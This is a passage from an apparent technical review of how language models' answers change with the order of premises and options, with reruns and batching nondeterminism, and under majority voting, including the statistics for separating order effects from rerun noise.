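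### Are facts easier to use in the order of the solution?

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, tested whether models do better when a problem gives its facts in the order the solution uses them. They chose problems from GSM8K, MATH and AIME (a hard American mathematics competition) whose original order differed from the solution's. GPT-4o listed the key facts in the order of a reference solution, then rewrote each problem with the facts in that order or in reverse. Four models, including GPT-4o, attempted each version up to 15 times. The researchers recorded whether at least one attempt was right and whether most were.

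GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on both measures when the facts were in solution order. For DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, solution order raised the chance that at least one attempt was right but barely changed how often the majority answer was right. Reversing the facts lowered scores by less than solution order raised them. In two cases, GPT-4o on AIME and GPT-3.5-turbo on MATH, scores were slightly higher with the facts reversed than in the original order.

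Those two cases suggest that GPT-4o's rewriting made some problems clearer regardless of the order of the facts. It is therefore fairer to compare the two rewritten versions with each other, and the one in solution order generally gives better results. But that order also adds information, because arranging the facts to follow a known solution hints at which step comes first.

Zhou and colleagues think that models learn from human text to use information in the order given, even where another order would work better. To test this without real mathematics, they gave 12 models 300 nonsense problems each and measured how far the order of terms in the reply departed from the order in the prompt. Models whose replies departed further ranked higher in mathematics and coding on a public leaderboard, with a correlation of 0.87. This fits their account, but strong models differ from weak ones in many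 other ways, so the correlation does not show that following the prompt's order holds the weak ones back.

A practical use of the finding is to sort premises before the model works on them. *Premises Reordering in Forward Chaining Improves LLM Symbolic Reasoning*, presented at ICLR 2026, describes a method that puts the premises in the order in which a forward proof would use them, then has the model translate them into a formal language for a logic solver. It outperformed other solver-based and prompt-based methods on three benchmarks. Much of the benefit probably comes from better translation, since a solver should in principle give the same result whatever the order of the formulas.

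### Premise order in newer models

Shuffling premises seems to matter much less to recent GPT models, at least on simple problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on chains of premises such as "A is in front of B". Shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Also rewording them, for example as "B is behind A", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.

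However, the 1.4 points are a net figure, so many more answers may have changed. When the same researchers added irrelevant statements, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% went from wrong to right, which left its accuracy almost unchanged.

On harder logic problems, order still affects models trained to reason. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) compares giving a problem's clauses in the order a program generated them with giving them in random order. The difference was statistically significant for every type of problem (p = 0.035 for one type and p < 0.003 for the others). Shuffling helped on one type, in which neighbouring clauses form chains that can lead a model to settle too early on the wrong structure.

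*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) finds that models can solve reordered problems while their hidden states still depend on the order.

### Rotating the options

Hanna and Feng tested GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on their 1,140 MMLU questions and on 1,172 school science questions from ARC-Challenge. They presented each question with its options in every rotation, which almost always meant four versions. The models either replied with a letter alone or reasoned briefly first. The researchers also sent 100 questions from each benchmark four times unchanged. The table gives the MMLU results as percentages, except for recall spread, which is in percentage points.

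| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy | Flip rate over rotations | Recall spread | Answers that changed over four identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 81.8 | 20.3 | 2.02 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 89.1 | 13.1 | 0.61 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 84.5 | 22.5 | 0.42 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 86.8 | 21.3 | 0.68 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 74.3 | 31.2 | 2.29 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 75.3 | 33.8 | 3.59 | 21 |
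| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 59.1 | 54.7 | 5.56 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 65.6 | 53.3 | 0.81 | 27 |

Without reasoning, the models changed their answers on between a fifth and just over half of the MMLU questions when the options were rotated. On the easier ARC-Challenge questions, the share ranged from 6.1% for GPT-4.1 mini to 30.0% for Llama.

Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall spread of only 0.42 but still flipped on 22.5% of questions, because its flips went in all directions and cancelled out. Llama's flips without reasoning clearly favored one direction, and reasoning removed most of that bias. The figures imply that the spread among the questions where Llama flipped fell from about 10 points to 1.5, while its flip rate hardly changed.

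Comparison with the identical runs suggests that reasoning does reduce Llama's sensitivity to order. If order had no effect, four rotations would produce about as many flips as four identical runs. Llama's flip rate exceeds that baseline by 45 points without reasoning and by 26 with it. The excess also falls for the other models, from about 20 points to 9 for both GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 30 to 13 for Qwen. On these figures, reasoning cuts the flips due to order by roughly half but adds flips unrelated to order.

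This estimate is rough because the baseline uses only 100 questions per model. Subtraction also misses questions that are both sensitive to order and unstable on a rerun, and reasoning probably makes these more common. If the two causes act independently, the share of questions sensitive to order is 1 − (1 − f)/(1 − r), where f is the flip rate over rotations and r is the flip rate over identical runs. For Llama, this share falls from 50% to 36%, which is a smaller drop than subtraction gives but still substantial.

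### Stability without accuracy

Hanna and Feng also tried several ways of making the answers more stable, and found that stability and accuracy often did not change together. In one method, the model first answers in its own words without seeing the options, then picks the option that best matches its answer. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, this lowered the flip rate from 20.3% to 12.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 82%. The comparison favours the method because the researchers generated the free answer once and rotated the options only in the matching step, so the flip rate leaves out any instability in the free answer. On ARC-Challenge, the same method raised Qwen's flip rate from 14.2% to 20.0% and lowered its accuracy by 5.4 points.

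Replacing the model in the matching step with a program that compares texts brings the flip rate to zero, since the program ignores order. But GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU then falls to 46.7%, probably because its free-form answers are often worded differently from the options. Scoring each option in a separate prompt also removes the effect of order. Across four models and two benchmarks, this raised accuracy in three cases and lowered it in five. A model that scores each option alone cannot compare the options or evaluate "all of the above".

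When the models answered directly, taking a majority vote over the four rotations had modest effects on accuracy. With four times as many requests, it raised Llama's MMLU accuracy from 59.1% to 61.9% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 81.8% to 82.1%. With reasoning, voting raised Llama's score from 65.6% to 70.7%. Voting helps only where the correct answer is the most common one across rotations, and many of the models' mistakes are the same in every order.

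### Is option order worse than rewording?

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared option order with other changes to a prompt. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three sets of factual questions and three surveys of opinions and values. For each question and each type of change, they computed a consistency score:

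C = (number of versions that gave the most common answer) / (number of versions)

Reordering the options appears to be by far the most damaging change. Mean consistency was 0.407 for option order, compared with 0.799 for new option labels, 0.808 for changes in layout, and 0.913 for paraphrased instructions. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for spelling mistakes, synonyms and logically equivalent instructions.

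The consistency score for option order depends heavily on whether the researchers compared the content of a model's choices or only the letters. Suppose a model answers "air" in all four rotations of the chemistry question about mixtures. If they compared content, its consistency is 1. If they compared letters, its consistency is 0.25, the lowest possible, because it replied A, B, C and D once each. A model that always replied "A" would get the opposite scores. Kamal and colleagues say they convert substituted labels, such as numbers, back to the original letters. For shuffled options, they mention keeping track of the correct answer where there is one, but do not describe converting the model's chosen letter back to the option it stood for.

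Hanna and Feng's results give a reason to suspect that the scores compare letters. Their least stable model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept the same answer on 45% of MMLU questions. Even if it had given four different answers to every other question, its consistency would have been 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.25, or about 0.59. Kamal and colleagues report a lower mean, 0.485, on factual questions, which include MMLU and ARC. This is not proof, because Kamal and colleagues identify their models only by family, and those models may have been less stable.

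The lowest possible consistency also depends on the number of versions. It is 0.5 with two versions and 0.25 with four. Kamal and colleagues do not give the number of versions for each type of change, so the gap between 0.407 and 0.913 is not a reliable measure of how much worse reordering is. The comparison between factual and opinion questions is a little more reliable, because both received the same changes. Paraphrasing, which leaves the answer letters where they were, gave a consistency of 0.938 on factual questions and 0.888 on opinion questions. Opinion questions do seem less stable, perhaps because they have no correct answer for the model to return to.

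### Do flips fall on near-ties?

If near-ties explain the flips, reordering should mainly change answers where a model rates two options as almost equally good. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, tested this with models that choose an option in a single pass, without writing anything. They needed a measure of the model's preferences that the order could not affect. They therefore showed the model one option at a time, asked whether it was correct, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

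weight of an option = P(yes) / P(no)

Each option's probability is its weight divided by the total for all options. The researchers then compared the model's answers to the full list before and after a shuffle.

With 20 options, Qwen3-8B changed 17.0% of its answers on a set of banking queries and 18.7% on a set of newsgroup posts. With two options, it changed about 5% on each. In at least 90% of the flips, the old answer or the new one was among the three options that the model rated highest when it judged each one alone. Both answers were in the top three in 43% to 80% of flips, depending on the model and the dataset. Flips therefore mostly involve the leading options, but those options aren't necessarily close in probability. For example, the top three could have probabilities of 98%, 1% and 0.5%.

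Dividing the questions by the model's certainty tests the near-tie explanation more directly. A shuffle changed Qwen3-8B's answers more often when the model was less certain. It changed more than a third of them when the top option had a probability below 0.8, about 17% when the probability was between 0.9 and 0.999, and still 7% when it was 0.999 or above.

However, the model was certain about most of the questions. When it judged each option alone, it gave one option at least 90% of the probability on 458 of the 600 questions with 20 options. A full shuffle changed 11.6% of its answers to those questions, or about 53, compared with 38.0% of its answers to the other 142, or about 54. So about half of the changed answers were on questions the model was certain about. For the other model, Gemma 4 12B, the share was slightly under half.

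The probabilities that Qwen3-8B assigned when choosing from the full list also suggest that near-ties do not explain its changed answers. Even in the least certain group of questions, its chosen answer had an average probability of 93%. A tiny numerical disturbance would not change an answer with that high a probability, so the new order must have shifted the probabilities substantially. Huang and colleagues also report that GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, always gave the same answer when they resent an identical request, but changed 13.2% of its answers after a shuffle. Uncertainty makes an answer easier to change, but in these cases the change comes from the order rather than chance.

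The order of the options that a model has effectively ruled out also affects its answers. Huang and colleagues kept the model's top three options in place, with the same letters, and shuffled only the other 17. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, compared with 14.0% when they shuffled only the top three and 17.8% when they shuffled all 20. A preference for certain letters or positions among the top three cannot explain the 15.3%, because those options did not move. One possibility is that the text before an option alters the hidden states computed for it, as causal attention allows.

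Answers can also flip in models without causal attention. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, studied Laya, a small decision model in which each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Reordering the options changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions. The flip rate was 54% in the third of questions where the model was least confident and 8% in the third where it was most confident. When they gave it 12 options with identical descriptions, the most favoured position received 18% of the probability and the least favoured 4%. The flip rate fell to 0.5% after they retrained the model with a layout that gives every option the same position and stops the options from drawing on one another.

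Laya's average accuracy was 41.6% on the questions where its answer flipped and 78.6% on the rest. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since Laya must be wrong at least once when its answer flips. But 41.6% is well below the highest accuracy possible on such questions, which is 67% for a question with three options and higher for one with more. Many of the flips were therefore between wrong answers or came from questions that the model rarely got right.

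### What is known about current models

GPT-6 Luna is the most recent general-purpose model in the option-order experiments. After one shuffle of the options, its flip rate ranged from 5.9% on the banking queries to 27.7% on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options and Luna's accuracy was 61.8%. On the same benchmark, Jev 1.13, a commercial model built for quick decisions, had a flip rate of only 7.7% and an accuracy of 81.8%. Both models are recent, so a model's age is a poor guide to its stability.

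These figures probably understate how many answers depend on order, because they come from only one shuffle per question. Khan and L found that two random orders revealed 77% of Laya's unstable questions when there were three options, but only 48% when there were 12.

Flip rates may also be low because the questions are easy. Khan and L ran the open model Gemma 4 31B on three of their sets and found flip rates between 0% and 2.4%, but the model's accuracy on those sets was 97% or higher.

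Huang and colleagues used a method that stopped the order of the options from affecting GPT-6 Luna's answers. It scores each option alone, keeps the best few, and compares those in every rotation of a fixed ranking. Luna's flip rate fell from 13.2% to zero, and its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 77.0%. The method also removed all of Gemma 4 12B's flips, but lowered its accuracy from 73.0% to 72.2%.

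Luna and Jev answered without written reasoning, but people usually let leading models reason at length on hard questions. The closest evidence for such long reasoning comes from Hanna and Feng's four small models, which reasoned only briefly. None of these studies compares option flips with a baseline of identical reruns in a leading model that reasons at length.

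## Experiments that run the same prompt again

Some answers that change after a reordering would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Resampling, which means running the identical prompt again, measures how often this happens. The words and their order stay the same, so cues, extra computation and limits on information flow cannot explain a changed answer.

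Answers vary between runs partly by design, because the model draws tokens at random when the temperature is above zero. Suppose this leads a model to answer "air" to the chemistry question in 60% of runs and "water" in the other 40%. Two runs will then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and five runs will all agree only 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but some variation remains.

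### Why answers differ at temperature zero

The remaining differences start with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are spaced 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

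A language model computes sums of this kind in every layer, and the order of the additions depends on how the chip divides the work. To save time, a server processes requests from different users together in a *batch*. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request can end up in batches of different sizes on different runs, and that the chip's routines split their sums differently depending on the batch size. The model's scores for the next token then differ slightly.

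The same prompt can give different results because the batch it is processed in varies. For a batch of fixed size and shape, the chip's routines can give exactly the same result every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing the 2025 analysis by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, therefore describes as incomplete the popular explanation that the chip's parallel operations finish in a random order.

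A slight difference in scores changes the output only if two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of one prompt that produced identical text until one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The texts then diverged. The gap between the underlying scores differed by about 0.125 between the runs, which is a single rounding step in BF16 for scores between 16 and 32.

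*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token predictions that a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, made alone and again in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. In all 62, the scores of the two leading tokens had been within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only 4.3% of all predictions. Repeating the predictions without a batch changed none of them. In a comparison of number formats, batching changed 320 predictions in BF16, 45 in the more precise FP16 and none in FP32.

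This is strong evidence that near-ties explain the differences at temperature zero. Reordering, by contrast, also changed answers that Qwen3-8B had given a high probability.

A change in 0.19% of tokens can affect most long answers, because every later token depends on the one that changed. If such changes occurred independently, 61% of 500-token answers would contain at least one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the texts a model wrote for GSM8K problems differed somewhere when it ran the problems in batches of 32 instead of one at a time. Many of these texts may still have reached the same final answer.

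Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 9.15 points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. That AIME set has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. The two models that do not reason at length varied by less than two points on both benchmarks, as one would expect if longer outputs contain more near-ties.

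Finding no differences in one setup is weak evidence that a model's output is repeatable in another. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching affected about half of the predictions on inputs of 256 tokens and none on inputs of 512. At 384 tokens, it affected about half in batches of 8 or 16 but none in batches of 32.

### Making the output repeatable

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Willison notes that the release demonstrated them on Qwen3-8B. The lab had run one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. According to Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, all the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and eight another. The 1,000 runs produced 80 different texts. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*,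 reports that the runs produced only one text with the new routines.

These methods slow the model down by about a factor of two, according to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. Yuan and colleagues' alternative stores a model's weights in 16 bits but computes in 32, which takes less memory than using 32 bits throughout. LLM-42 keeps the fast routines and checks each token against a repeatable recomputation. MarginGate, a related method, rechecks only the tokens whose top candidates were nearly tied, which made up 18.56% of tokens in a test on Llama-3.1-8B.

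Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained small models to widen the gap between the two most likely tokens. The share of GSM8K outputs that changed with batching fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

Repeatable output helps engineers find faults and lets researchers reproduce a score, but it does not increase the model's confidence in its answer. When two tokens are almost tied, adding numbers in a fixed order makes the model select the same one every time. A trivial edit to the prompt could still change which token it selects, but rerunning the same prompt would no longer reveal the near tie.

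### How far scores move between runs

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration 30 times on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and writing sonnets. They compared 12 models, and also ten strategies for using one model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Some strategies generate one answer, while others call the model many times and search through the results.

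On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the best strategy outscored the second best in only 77% of paired runs, and the best model outscored the second best in 88%. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a 77% win rate means the better strategy's true advantage is about one standard deviation of a single run's score. Averaging five runs of each strategy would raise the win rate to about 95%, so reruns are a good way to find out which of two systems does better on a particular set of questions.

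The scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Batching likely contributed, since these strategies produce long outputs or chains of calls in which one early difference can change everything after it. Consistent with this, Hanna and Feng found that their models, at temperature zero, changed more answers across identical runs when they reasoned first. But the strategies in ReasonBENCH also have their own randomness, and the paper does not isolate the cause.

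Some of the search strategies rely on a model's own ratings of partial solutions to a number puzzle. Replacing those ratings with correct ones raised the scores and narrowed their spread. Clearer prompts raised the scores without making them more stable. More reasoning effort made the output longer but did not reliably improve the scores or their stability.

ReasonBENCH also divides the variance of scores on individual questions among possible causes, and attributes only 0.6% to 1.2% to "repeat effects". These are shifts that affect a whole run, such as a system doing better across the board, so the small figure does not show that reruns hardly matter. If a system gets one question right and another wrong in one run, and the reverse in the next, its total score stays the same. Such changes fall into the unexplained remainder, which is about a quarter of the variance.

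### The variance ceiling

A benchmark score is uncertain because the model's answers vary from run to run and because the benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. Reruns reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds with 16 models and 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. They ran every problem on each model five times with each of two prompts at a temperature of 0.3, which gave 15,840 results.

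Let pᵢ be the probability that a model solves problem i on a single run. A run scores 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Let W be the average of this quantity over all problems, which is the within-question variance, and let B be the variance of pᵢ from one problem to another. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

Var(score) = (B + W/R) / N

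Increasing R shrinks W/R towards zero but leaves B untouched. One run gives a variance of (B + W)/N, and infinitely many runs give B/N. The ratio of the two is the *variance ceiling*, the largest factor by which reruns can reduce the variance:

ceiling = (B + W) / B = 1 + W/B

The median ceiling was 1.34 across the 14 models that the researchers could compare fairly. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so unlimited reruns shrink the interval to 1/√1.34, or 86%, of its original width. Running 34% more problems once each would narrow it by the same amount.

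GPT-4.1, for example, scored about 60%, with W = 0.0545 and B = 0.1883. The formula gives a 95% margin of error of ±9.7 points with one run per problem, ±8.8 with five and ±8.5 with unlimited runs.

The ceiling is low because most problems are either easy or too hard for a given model. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The highest ceiling was 1.71, which would allow the interval to narrow by 23%. A higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty would raise the ceiling, so 1.34 would not hold for every experiment.

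The ceiling applies to claims about how well a model would do on new problems of the same kind. If only these 99 problems matter, B drops out and the variance is W/(NR), which reruns can reduce without limit. GPT-4.1's margin from five runs is then about ±2 points. Reruns can therefore determine which strategy is better on a given benchmark, but they add little to what we can learn from it about other questions.

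### Reruns of one question are not independent evidence

Five runs of 99 problems produce 495 results, and it is tempting to treat them as 495 separate observations. But a model that solves a problem once will probably solve it again, so the second result adds little information. Zhou, Wen and colleagues measure this overlap by the share of the variance that lies between questions, ρ = B/(B + W), which had a median of 0.744. Treating the runs as independent understates the variance by a factor of:

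1 + (R − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.744 ≈ 4.0

The 495 results carry about as much information as 124 independent ones, so treating them all as independent makes the confidence interval half as wide as it should be. In simulations, intervals that should have contained the true average 95% of the time did so only 60% to 72% of the time. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the 16-model ranking were too close to separate.

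Significance tests go wrong in the same way. Suppose repeating a prompt turns three wrong answers into right ones and one right answer into a wrong one. The McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.63, so the difference could easily be luck. If the experimenter then runs both versions ten times, gets the same answers each time and counts every run as a separate question, the counts become 30 and 10 and the p-value falls to 0.002, although the evidence still comes from only four questions. A sound analysis averages each question's runs before comparing the two versions across questions.

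Ignoring a different kind of dependence overstates the uncertainty instead. When two versions of a prompt or model answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, but some tests treat the scores as independent. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate that this makes the standard error 2.2 times too large in a typical case, where accuracy is 50% and a tenth of the answers switch between right and wrong. By comparing answers question by question, they could attribute a drop of only 0.79 points to compressing Llama-3.1-8B, with a p-value of about 0.00002. They also stress that answers often flip at temperature zero even when the model is unchanged, so flips alone do not show that it has got worse.

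### Majority voting

Reruns can also produce a better answer. In majority voting, a program runs the prompt several times and takes the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability p on each run. With five runs, the vote is correct if three, four or five of them are right:

P(vote correct) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6 this is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or 68%. For p = 0.4 it is 32%. Voting favours the answer the model gives most often, so it raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. On a benchmark split equally between questions with p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, accuracy would be 50% with or without voting.

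When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. If a model gives the correct answer in 30% of runs and each of seven wrong answers in 10%, a vote over enough runs will almost always pick the correct answer. But if one wrong answer comes up in 40% of runs, the vote will almost always pick that one instead.

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced voting over chains of thought in 2022 and called it *self-consistency*. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 runs per problem. Answers to these problems are numbers, so wrong solutions can produce many different answers while correct solutions agree.

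Voting helps small models less on hard multiple-choice questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two models 64 times on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single run, voting made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This can happen because the losses are often small. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a question the model gets right in 10% of runs, but it can raise accuracy by up to 55 points on one the model gets right in 45% of runs.

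A model's own signals are a poor guide to when voting helps. Bahuguna tried using agreement among the first few runs and the model's uncertainty about individual tokens to decide when to vote, but neither raised accuracy noticeably above always voting. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, used signals from a single greedy run to skip between 45% and 99% of the votes while keeping about 98% of the accuracy. This saves computation, but the accuracy figure is uncertain, with lower bounds between 76% and 86%. Another option is to replace the vote's winner after extra reasoning or checking. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) finds that methods with similar gains in accuracy can differ greatly in how many correct answers they replace with wrong ones.

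A model can give the same answer in most runs and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 outputs, with 50 runs for each question. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. In a smaller check with ten runs on each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same 80% threshold on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. GPQA is unusually hard, so the error rates would be lower on easier questions, and some of its answer keys may be mistaken.

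Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match each other. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models eight times per problem on five benchmarks, with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose in all ten comparisons, including from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. More matching errors should make majority voting less useful, but reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the runs were right, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, across eight models, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning. Althoubi also tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

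### Counting any success

Some studies count a question as solved if at least one of k runs is correct, a measure called *pass@k*. If the runs are independent, its value is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single run is correct. The table compares it with other ways of scoring five runs.

| Correct on a single run | Majority of five correct | At least one of five correct | All five correct |
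|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 99% | 8% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 41% | 0.001% |

A model that is right on 40% of runs scores very high or very low depending on the measure. Pass@k makes sense where something can identify the correct attempt, such as a set of tests for a computer program. A user without such a check cannot tell which of the five answers to believe, and a vote will usually select a wrong one. The last column matters most for a system that must work every time.

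These figures describe one question at a time, so putting a model's average score into the formulas gives the wrong result. In the programming study, GPT-4.1 averaged 59.6% and solved 47.5% of the problems on all five runs. If every problem had a 59.6% chance of success, it would have solved only about 8% on all five. The actual share was higher because the model mostly succeeded on the same problems each time.

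### The rerun baseline

The *rerun baseline* is the flip rate between identical runs. Only flips above this baseline count as sensitivity to order.

Suppose an experimenter asks 200 questions three times each, twice in the original order and once with the options rotated. Compared with the first run, the identical rerun changes 12 answers (6%) and the rotation changes 30 (15%). Subtracting the rerun's 6% leaves an estimated order effect of 9 percentage points, not 15. To test whether this difference could be due to chance, the experimenter counts the questions that changed in only one of the two comparisons. If six questions changed in both, then 24 changed only after the rotation and six only on the rerun. If order had no effect, each of these 30 questions would be equally likely to be in either group, and the McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.001.

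The two flip rates must come from the same number of runs, because more runs give an answer more chances to change. Suppose a model ignores order. On a tenth of the questions, it gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and on the rest it never changes its answer. Two runs will disagree on 4.8% of all questions, while four runs will show at least one change on 8.4%. Comparing four rotations with only two identical runs would make order appear to have an effect of 3.6 percentage points.

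Ok and colleagues made the comparison properly for three OpenAI models on MMLU, asking for a one-letter reply. The figures are percentages of questions.

| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Two identical runs disagree | Two different orders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2 | 16.8 | 21.0 |

GPT-6 Luna's answers differ between orders a third of the time, but that is only 4.2 percentage points more often than they differ between identical runs. Without this baseline, all of the differences would seem to come from order. For the other two models, the experiment detects no effect of order.

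These results conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that GPT-6 Luna never changed its answer when they sent the same request again. The two teams' different questions and prompts may explain the conflict, but neither study settles whether they do. Either way, a baseline from one experiment can't safely be used in another.

In other systems, order has a clear effect. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports that reordering changed 20.0% of the labels that Jev, a model built for quick decisions, gave to a set of questions, while identical repeats changed only one in 60. Researchers also use identical repeats as a baseline for models that grade other models' work. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), one such judge reversed 2.0% of its verdicts on an unchanged rerun.

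Reordering the options can change a model's preferred answer even when disagreement rises only slightly above the baseline. Suppose a model chooses "air" over "water" in 60% of runs with one order and in 40% with another. Two runs with the same order disagree 48% of the time, and two runs with different orders disagree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), an excess of only four points. GPT-6 Luna's excess of 4.2 points could therefore reflect larger shifts in its preferences.

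Comparing the most common answers from many runs of each order helps separate the effect of order from chance. Ding ran 48 GPQA questions with the options in three orders, 50 times per order. GPT-4.1's most common answer was the same in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. With 50 runs, chance could change the most common answer when two answers were nearly tied, but would rarely do so otherwise. Some of the agreement between identical runs therefore came from keeping the options in the same order.

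## Theory and experiments inside the network

Ok and Lee tested 21 causal models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions about short passages. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the answer options and 54.5% when it came after. Because these models are open, the researchers could also alter the computation inside them and see how the answers changed, which tests an explanation more directly than comparing answers does.

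### What the options' hidden states can contain

Suppose a question asks where Marie went, the options are Lyon, Paris, Nice and Lille, and the passage says that she took a train to Lyon. With the passage last, the hidden states for "Lyon" would be exactly the same if the passage had Marie travel to Nice. Ok and Lee write this as:

I(h_O ; C | Q, O) = 0

Here h_O is the hidden states of the options, C is the passage, Q is the question and O is the text of the options. I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When the passage comes last, the question and options fully determine the options' states, so once Q and O are known, those states carry no information about the passage. If the passage comes first, the states can depend on it, and the mutual information can be above zero.

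In either order, the last token before the answer can draw on both the passage and the options. Ok and Lee argue that putting the passage last causes trouble because it leaves more of the computation to that token. With the passage first, the states for an option such as "Lyon" can already reflect how well it matches the passage, so at the last token the model only has to find the best match. With the passage last, the model has to compare the options with the passage at the last token, in a single pass through the layers, and it cannot revise the options' states.

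The formula is correct, but it does not predict a drop in accuracy. Ok and Lee acknowledge that an ideal last step could make up for what the options' states lack. They also leave out that in both orders the network processes one part of the prompt without the other. The passage's hidden states can contain information about the question and the options only when the passage comes last, and the network could then do some of the matching at the passage tokens, before it reaches the last token. Only experiments can show which order lowers accuracy more.

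### Tests of rival explanations

Another possible explanation is that prompts with the passage last are rare in training data. If so, chat models should have a larger gap than the base models they come from, because prompts with the passage first are more common in chat training data. In nine matched pairs, the average gap was 14.1 points for the chat models and 14.7 for the base models. Ok and Lee also added five solved examples with the passage last to the prompt, which raised accuracy only from 54.5% to 57.6%.

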